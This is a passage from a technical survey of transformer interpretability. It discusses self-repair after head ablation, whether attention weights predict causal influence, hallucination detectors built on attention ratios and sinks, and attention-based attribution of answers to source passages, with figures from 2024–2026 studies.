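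Much of the rest may come from components that oppose the removed head all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed:

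$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

For 68 of the 81 components, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal. If a component had switched on only when the signal failed, its contribution would have stayed flat until then and risen afterwards. The slope $\gamma$ was negative for 52 of the 68. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights because they oppose the signal in normal operation and stop opposing it when it is removed. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the sentences about Mary and John followed the same linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights.

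*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup head in the same model that could fit this account. In the intact model, the head already attends to the right name with a weight of 0.29, but contributes only 0.07 to the model's preference for it. After the researchers removed the name movers, its contribution rose to 0.21. A dormant head may have become active, but the contributions would also be 0.07 and 0.21 if the head could contribute 0.21 by itself and the name movers normally reduced that by 0.14.

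Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. Their evidence is good for the cases they studied, but they chose the 81 components because these promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and ordinary text may be messier. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information, one at a time, from a model with 410 million parameters. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. When the researchers cut only the direct path from the removed heads to the backup heads, the backup heads did not respond, so whatever triggers them must partly take another route.

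On any of these explanations, the head was doing something before it was removed. A small change in output shows how well the rest of the model works without it.

### Attention and influence in three studies from 2026

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tested whether language models would retain earlier context better if they attended more to function words and punctuation. The researchers added a bias of up to 2 to the scores of these tokens in every head and layer. With the largest bias, the average attention on function tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24%. The effects on the models were small or mixed:

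| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the bias on retention of context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by up to 2.8 percentage points at short range, worse by up to 1.5 at long range, and about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse by up to 5 percentage points |

Two seeds are too few to establish that the bias harms the larger LLaMA model. The researchers also confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. Some of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the bias may not have moved much attention.

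The paper concludes that function words help through the information in their hidden states, not through the attention they receive. Its evidence is that inserting a comma at a clause boundary damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than inserting a random content word did. But a position can use another position's hidden state only by attending to it. The null results suggest that the *amount* of attention was not holding these models back. Training may already have given function words about as much attention as is useful, in which case adding more would not help even if the existing attention mattered a great deal. Blocking attention to these words would be a better test of whether the existing attention matters.

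The same paper also argues that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but its main evidence suggests the opposite. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B's attention had fallen less than LLaMA-3.2-1B's, and OPT also ranked the right name above three distractors more often, in 84% of trials compared with 58.5%. Two models are too few to establish a relationship, but this comparison isn't evidence against one.

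A small transformer trained on number theory shows a clearer mismatch between attention and influence. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 models to classify elliptic curves, a kind of equation, by rank. A curve's rank describes how many independent families of rational solutions it has. Each model received a list of 128 numbers per curve and classified about 99% of curves correctly. Konda then patched the input positions of one representative model one at a time, averaging the results over 200 pairs of curves.

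Patching the 31st number had the largest effect, restoring 3.4% of the difference between the two outputs, but that number received less than 1% of the attention in the head that the paper reports. Patching the 11th number restored less than 1% of the difference, although it received 10.1% of the attention, so someone using the heatmap to find the most influential number would have picked the wrong one.

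The attention pattern still indicated which type of number mattered. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others, and 198 of the 200 first-layer heads across the 50 models attended more to prime than to composite positions. Seven of the ten most influential positions were prime.

The model classifies a curve from a special extra position, which can receive information about the 128 numbers only through attention, so the 31st number must also have reached the output through attention. Another head may have carried it, or a small weight may have multiplied a large vector. The position scores in the constructed film reviews had the same effect. No single number had much influence in this model, so the exact ranking may be less stable than the contrast between the 31st and the 11th.

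In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. In their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, they blocked sets of 100 heads from attending to the picture and measured how much the probability of the right answer dropped. As a control, they subtracted the drop for a picture that didn't show the object in question.

Blocking the 100 heads with the most attention on the picture had no measurable effect (−0.002). But blocking either of two sets of heads that attended from the words of a question such as "Find the truck" to the relevant region lowered the probability by 0.12 to 0.13, more than blocking any of 250 random sets from the same layers. Heads that attended to that region from the *last* word of the prompt put just as much attention on pictures, but blocking them had almost no effect.

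A head's share of attention on the picture therefore did not predict whether it was necessary, but a more specific attention pattern did. Kadir and Sonntag also found that blocking the heads only at the positions of the question and answer options did as much damage as blocking them everywhere, while blocking them only at the last position did none. The null result for the most picture-focused heads could also reflect self-repair, since the other heads could still attend to the picture. The pattern also did not hold in Qwen3.5-9B, where blocking a set of heads chosen from the last word lowered the probability by 0.22, about as much as blocking the sets chosen from the question.

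They also tried to redirect the heads with a very strong bias towards one of four pictures. No chosen set steered the answer better than random sets from the same layers. The random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, with a positive score meaning that the answer followed the bias. A researcher who compares a chosen set with a single random one could therefore reach almost any conclusion. These results are for one strength of bias, and a pilot test suggested that a weaker bias may separate some chosen sets from random ones.

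### Four claims about a head

Researchers often say that a head "performs" some task, such as addition. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four claims that such a statement can conflate, and tests them on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about adding and subtracting times.

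| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the behaviour depends on the head | Remove it | Removing five heads divided the probability of the right answer by about 6.5, and by at most 1.6 for other kinds of question |
| Decodability: its output contains information about the task | Train a simple classifier on its output | The classifier could tell what kind of question the model had received |
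| Reversal: its own output can repair the damage | Remove it, then restore its output in the same prompt | Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage |
| Transfer: its output carries the operation to a new prompt | Copy its output from an addition question into a subtraction question | The answer to the addition question became more likely, but a control made it more likely still |

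For the control, Quirke copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target. Copying from an addition question raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.21, while the control raised it by 1.34. The head's output evidently affects the answer, but not by carrying the instruction to add. Without the control, the experiment would have looked like a successful transfer.

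None of the heads that Quirke tested passed all four tests. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it may have been too insensitive to detect some successful transfers. A similar method transferred a known task signal in Qwen when the new prompt left the task open, raising success from 27% to 80%. It failed when the new prompt explicitly asked for something else, as the prompts did in the test of the heads. The heads may therefore carry operations in a form that this test cannot transfer.

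The four claims also help interpret attention patterns. In the bracket models, cutting a link showed that attention to the matching bracket was necessary. The backup heads in GPT-2 attend to the right name, so their attention contains information about the answer, although the model does not need them while the name movers work. The name movers' attention shows how the intact model reaches its answer, but it is hardly necessary by the knockout test. Evidence against one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence against the others.

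### What a null result leaves open

If knocking out a head or link leaves the output unchanged, the model can produce that output without it, but the head or link may still have contributed before the knockout. A head may have done nothing, or another head may have replaced it, a component that opposed it may have weakened, or rescaling may have hidden part of the effect of removing it. Researchers can begin to separate these possibilities by measuring the head's direct effect in the intact model and by holding later components fixed while they remove the head.

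Researchers can also remove several heads together. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. Removing only one doesn't change performance, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* raises the same problem for redundant heads. Testing every combination is impossible in a large model. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and Llama-3.1-70B has about 13 million, and redundant groups can be larger than pairs. The name movers and their backups, for example, form a group of eleven.

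A null result from biasing attention shows only that a particular shift, in particular heads and over a particular range, did not change the behaviour researchers measured. They need to confirm that the attention moved where they expected an effect, and that the same method can change the output in a case where it should, as cutting the right link did in the bracket models.

Attention patterns can help researchers decide which heads to remove together. Some heads in GPT-2 small are known backups, which the intact model barely uses but relies on after losing other heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how much each head attended to the right name when nothing had been removed. A randomly chosen backup head scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen ordinary head about 96% of the time.

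## Attention read from language models without altering them

Reading attention from an unaltered model, as in the search for backup heads, takes little extra computation because the model already computes most of the weights. Researchers have used such readings to flag statements that a source doesn't support, estimate which passages an answer depends on, and study wrong answers.

### Flagging unsupported statements

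A language model that summarises an article sometimes adds details that the article doesn't contain. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that this happens more often when the model attends less to the source and more to the text it has just written. For each head and each new token, they computed a *lookback ratio*:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{source}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{source}} + \bar{A}_{\text{own}}}$$

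Here $\bar{A}_{\text{source}}$ is the average weight per source token, and $\bar{A}_{\text{own}}$ is the average weight per token the model has already written. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its weight on a source of 100 tokens and 0.2 on ten tokens of the model's own text. The averages are 0.008 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.29.

Chuang and colleagues' main model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, has 1,024 heads and therefore 1,024 ratios per token. They averaged each ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on the averages to predict whether the source supports that text. The regression gives each ratio a fixed coefficient. The training examples came from the model's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o, marked the unsupported parts, and its labels matched people's in 97% of a sample of 70.

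The table compares this detector with one trained on the model's hidden states. Each score is an AUROC, the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a randomly chosen supported stretch of text above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing scores 50.

| Test | Ratios, trained on questions | Ratios, trained on summaries | Hidden states, trained on questions | Hidden states, trained on summaries |
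|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked stretches, same task | 91.2 | 88.8 | 91.4 | 83.3 |
| Marked stretches, other task | 85.3 | 82.0 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Eight-token windows, same task | 87.1 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 95.2 |
| Eight-token windows, other task | 66.1 | 66.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 |

The first two rows use stretches of text that GPT-4o had already marked. In real use, the text isn't marked in advance, so the detector has to scan it in short windows, as in the last two rows.

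Attention therefore contains information about unsupported text, but the pattern differs between heads and is less simple than Chuang and colleagues had supposed. For some heads, more attention to the source went with supported text, while for others more attention to the model's own text did. A detector using only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients scored 75.4 on the other task, and one using only the 100 most negative scored 74.4. The 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign reached 82.8, close to the 85.3 for all heads. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the first kind of head ties the text to the source and the second keeps the text consistent with itself.

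They also used the detector to improve summaries. The model produced eight candidate continuations at a time, and the program kept the one the detector rated best. Out of 1,000 summaries, the number with unsupported content fell from 510 to 414. This procedure chooses among continuations the model has already generated and doesn't change the attention weights, so the improvement shows that the detector can rank alternatives, but not that attention to the source made the chosen text accurate.

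### Other tasks and other models

A detector of this kind learns which attention patterns accompanied errors in a sample of texts. It can predict errors in similar texts, but the same patterns may not accompany errors elsewhere. When moved from questions to summaries, the lookback detector lost 21 points and the detector based on hidden states lost nearly 40 (last two rows of the table).

Lookback Lens still does well within a single model and dataset. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, retrained it for each of 28 combinations of model and dataset, and its AUROC ranged from 74 to 88. Several of the datasets contain mathematics problems or factual questions with no source document. The ratio of attention on the prompt to attention on the answer predicted errors there too, so neglect of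 a source can't be the only reason it works.

Applying the detector to a new model is a harder test. Chuang and colleagues tried it on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a larger model in the same family, which has 1,600 heads. They first fitted a linear map between the two models' heads, using texts that both models had processed. On marked stretches from a different task, the transferred detector scored 73.5 and 78.2, compared with 84.0 and 84.3 for a detector trained on the larger model itself.

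Without such a map, Lookback Lens fails on models it wasn't trained on. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on five language models and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. Lookback Lens averaged 51.5, no better than guessing. A much simpler signal, the model's own probabilities for its tokens, averaged 59.8.

A head's number identifies it only within its own model. Each head's output passes through its own block of learned weights before it is combined with the others, so renumbering the heads in a layer and moving the blocks to match leaves the layer's computation unchanged. For one unsupported token, Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the ratios of heads with the same layer and number in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found a correlation of 0.04. At one layer and number, the ratio was near the maximum in Llama-2-7B and near zero in Mistral-7B.

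They therefore designed a detector whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads. It averaged 69.4 on the unseen models, or 65.6 when it used attention without token probabilities. It scored 67.7 on two further datasets, across ten combinations of dataset and model that were new to it. Some patterns that accompany errors evidently recur across models, although a detector that scores below 70 misses many errors. Another language model also supplied the labels for several of the six original models. A company could also train its model to fool a detector like this, as it could with heatmaps.

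*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) feeds the ratios into a larger detector, keeping only the heads whose ratios differ most between true and false answers. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes full attention maps as impractical for long outputs, because the number of weights grows with the square of the length. Bar-Shalom and colleagues process the weights as the model produces each token, which added 6 to 8% to the time per token on one example. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) compare the model's internal vectors, rather than its attention, with and without the source documents. This changes the input, so it is closer to an experiment than to observation.

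### Heavy weights on nearly empty vectors

An attention sink, such as the meaningless marker that often begins a text, may receive much of a head's attention, but whether it matters to the head's output depends on what the head reads there. The output at position $u$ is

$$o_u = \sum_i \alpha_{ui}\, v_i$$

where $\alpha_{ui}$ is the weight on position $i$ and $v_i$ is the *value vector*, the vector that the head reads from that position. The contribution of position $i$ has length $\alpha_{ui}\lVert v_i\rVert$. Suppose the first token receives a weight of 0.8 and has a value vector of length 0.1, while the word "Paris" receives 0.1 and has a vector of length 2. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.08 and "Paris" one of length 0.2. A heatmap of the raw weights would make the first token look eight times as important, though it contributes less than half as much.

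Binkowski and colleagues report that sinks on meaningless tokens tend to have small value vectors, as in this example, but that some other sinks have large ones and can dominate a head's output. Multiplying the attention weight by the length of the value vector distinguishes the two kinds. This product is more informative than the weight alone, but it describes only the head's output. A long vector may point in a direction that does not affect later layers, or two long vectors may cancel out. In the small film-review classifier, the position score took direction into account, so it could show what each word contributed.

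Sinks also distort averages. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* measured how attention falls with distance, averaging over every head and layer. At almost every distance, average attention was lower than at five tokens. But at exactly 100 tokens, it jumped to about 3.7 times the five-token value in LLaMA-3.2-1B and about 2.6 times in OPT-1.3B. The researchers traced the jump to positions 100 tokens after the start of the text, which brought attention to the first token into the average. They excluded that distance from their analysis.

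The lookback ratio has the same weakness. In the example above, the source had 0.8 of the weight and a ratio of 0.29. If 0.6 of that 0.8 is on the first token of the prompt, the other 99 tokens average 0.002, and the ratio without the first token is 0.09. A trained detector can partly correct for this because it learns a separate coefficient for each head, but a person who sees a high ratio may mistake a sink for careful use of the source.

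A sink can still be informative. Binkowski and colleagues built a detector, SinkProbe, using only the few largest *sink scores* in each head. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives from the tokens after it. SinkProbe was the best of seven attention-based methods in 23 of the 28 combinations, but its lead over the next best was under 2% in 21 of those 23. The detector relied most on sinks with long value vectors, although the largest sink, usually the marker at the start of the text, already gave a strong signal.

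This makes sense if the weight on the sink is useful as a measure of how much attention the head gives to other tokens. A head's weights sum to one, so the weight on the first token shows how much is left for the rest, even if the head reads almost nothing from the first token itself. Binkowski and colleagues call the signal correlational and suggest altering the sinks to test whether they contribute to errors.

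Pooling different kinds of attention can obscure a signal. *MAGIC* (2026) looks for errors in two models that answer questions about medical images. Detection was weakest with pooled attention and better with attention to the text or attention to the image alone. Using both as separate inputs gave the best AUROC in all six tests.

### Predicting what removal would do

Removing passages from a long prompt and rerunning the model shows which ones an answer depends on, but it takes many runs for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked whether attention could predict the results. Their method, AT2, gives each passage $s$ the score

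$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the passage while the model writes the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for that head.

Suppose one head gives two passages weights of 0.30 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.10 and 0.60. A plain average ranks the second passage higher, at 0.325 against 0.20. If the first head's weights predict the effects of removal well and the second's predict them badly, the heads' coefficients might be 1 and 0.1. The first passage then ranks higher, at 0.31 against 0.11.

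To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples. For each example, they removed 32 random sets of passages, one set at a time, by blocking all attention to them. They chose the coefficients whose summed scores correlated best with the probability that the model would still give the same answer. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

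They checked the scores against actual removal in two ways. First, they removed the five highest-scoring passages or tokens and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Second, they removed random sets and compared the ranking of the real effects with the ranking the scores predicted. On both measures, AT2 consistently beat gradients and the plain average of all heads. It did about as well as a method that runs new removals for every answer and needs at least 32 runs to reach that level. The plain average did particularly poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, although that model's individual heads contained enough information for AT2 to work.

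AT2 provides better evidence about causes than Lookback Lens does, because its coefficients come from experiments on the model. For a new text, though, its scores only predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, which suggests that the predictions hold up under modest changes of data.

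AT2 adds the scores of separate passages, so it can't represent duplicated evidence. When two passages contain the same evidence, removing either one has a negligible effect but removing both has a large one, and no pair of fixed scores can predict both results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that AT2 is limited because the model attends to information relevant to all its likely next tokens. If "cat" and "dog" are almost equally likely, the model will probably attend to evidence for each, although it generates only one.

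*Jevidence* (2026), a successor to AT2, shows how easily scores meant to measure a passage's influence can reflect its relevance instead. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues adapted AT2 to language models that choose between fixed answers without writing any text. They trained a linear readout of attention to predict how much the probability of the chosen answer would fall if a given passage were removed, and compared its top-ranked passages with the evidence that people had marked for 3,279 questions. The readout matched people's choices better than AT2 did. In 20 of 24 models, its top-ranked passage was also marked as evidence more often than the passage whose removal actually lowered the probability most, although the readout had been trained to predict that drop.

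Removal and the readout worked about equally well where a single passage could change the answer. The readout did better where the evidence was duplicated and where the model could answer without the text. When evidence is duplicated, attention may reveal evidence that the model used but didn't need, such as "brilliant" in the review that also contained "superb". When the model could answer without the text, a highlighted passage may have had no part in the answer. The readout also found the evidence for the right answer when the model had given a wrong one. This helps a person check the answer, which is what Cheng and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't explain why the model was wrong.

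### Attention to a false claim

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) gave ten language models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. Models often answered wrongly when X was false, apparently because they judged the claim instead of answering the question. For false claims, they answered correctly 25% of the time when they checked the facts in their written reasoning, compared with 76% otherwise.

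For each false claim, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim's words, averaged over all heads and layers. In all ten models, the average share was higher for questions the model answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. It was largest in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, where the share was 7.1% for wrong answers and 3.8% for right ones, and almost absent in Llama 3.2 3B. Longer claims receive more attention, but the difference remained significant in the same nine models when the researchers held claim length constant.

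Several explanations would fit this consistent association. Attention to the claim might lead a model to check the facts and then answer the wrong question. Or something else, such as how blatantly false the claim is, might cause both the attention and the error. The claim's share could also rise because less attention rests on the first token, the sink, which leaves more for the rest of the prompt. Comparing the claim's share with that of the other words in the question would help rule this out. A difference between averages also doesn't show how well attention would predict a single answer.

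Nguyen and Salim reduced attention to the claim while the models wrote their answers, to test whether that attention affected accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4%, averaged over true and false claims. Its accuracy at judging whether the claims were true fell by only about one point, so it hadn't simply become more likely to say yes. Eight other models changed by about one point or less, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse by 2.4 points. Some of the eight were already right more than 94% of the time and had little room to improve, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which had the largest difference in attention, stayed at about 64%.

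The association appeared in nine models, and there is good evidence that attention played a causal role in one. The null results don't rule out a causal role in the others, because Nguyen and Salim measured attention from the last token of the prompt but suppressed it only from the tokens of the answer. The attention that predicted errors was still in place and could already have passed on the information that caused them.

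### The most attended message

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, also compared attention with behaviour. They gave Qwen3.5-4B 50 tasks that required a tool that always failed. After repeated failures, the program inserted a message, and the researchers recorded whether the model eventually gave up. One message was a first-person reassurance that the model could stop. Another contained the same words in random order. The table shows each message's length and how much attention it received from the model's latest 50 tokens.

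| Message | Words | Share of attention | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, scrambled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

The scrambled message drew the most attention but barely changed behaviour. The model averaged 33.3 attempts per task with it and 33.2 with no message. The coherent version drew less attention but was the only message with a clear effect.

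Santana and Vico conclude that attention follows how surprising the words are. The comparison between the scrambled and coherent versions supports this, because both contain the same words. Length is a simpler explanation for the other four rows. Among the coherent messages, attention rises with each increase in length, from 24 words to 42, as expected when it is totaled over all the words in a message. Nguyen and Salim controlled for length for this reason.

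The experiment used one small model, and its attention figures come from a single layer on 36 of the 50 tasks. Of the model's 32 layers, 24 use linear attention, which has no comparable weights to record, and the messages might have ranked differently in the other seven. Even so, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that the text with the most attention in a layer must have the most influence on what the model does.

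Santana and Vico's result is compatible with the association that Nguyen and Salim found. Nguyen and Salim compared right and wrong answers to questions with the same form, where extra attention on the claim may indicate that a model is checking it. Santana and Vico compared messages with different wording, and a head may put weight on a scrambled sentence just because it is odd. A threshold learned from one set of prompts would therefore need retesting before anyone used it to compare prompts of another kind.
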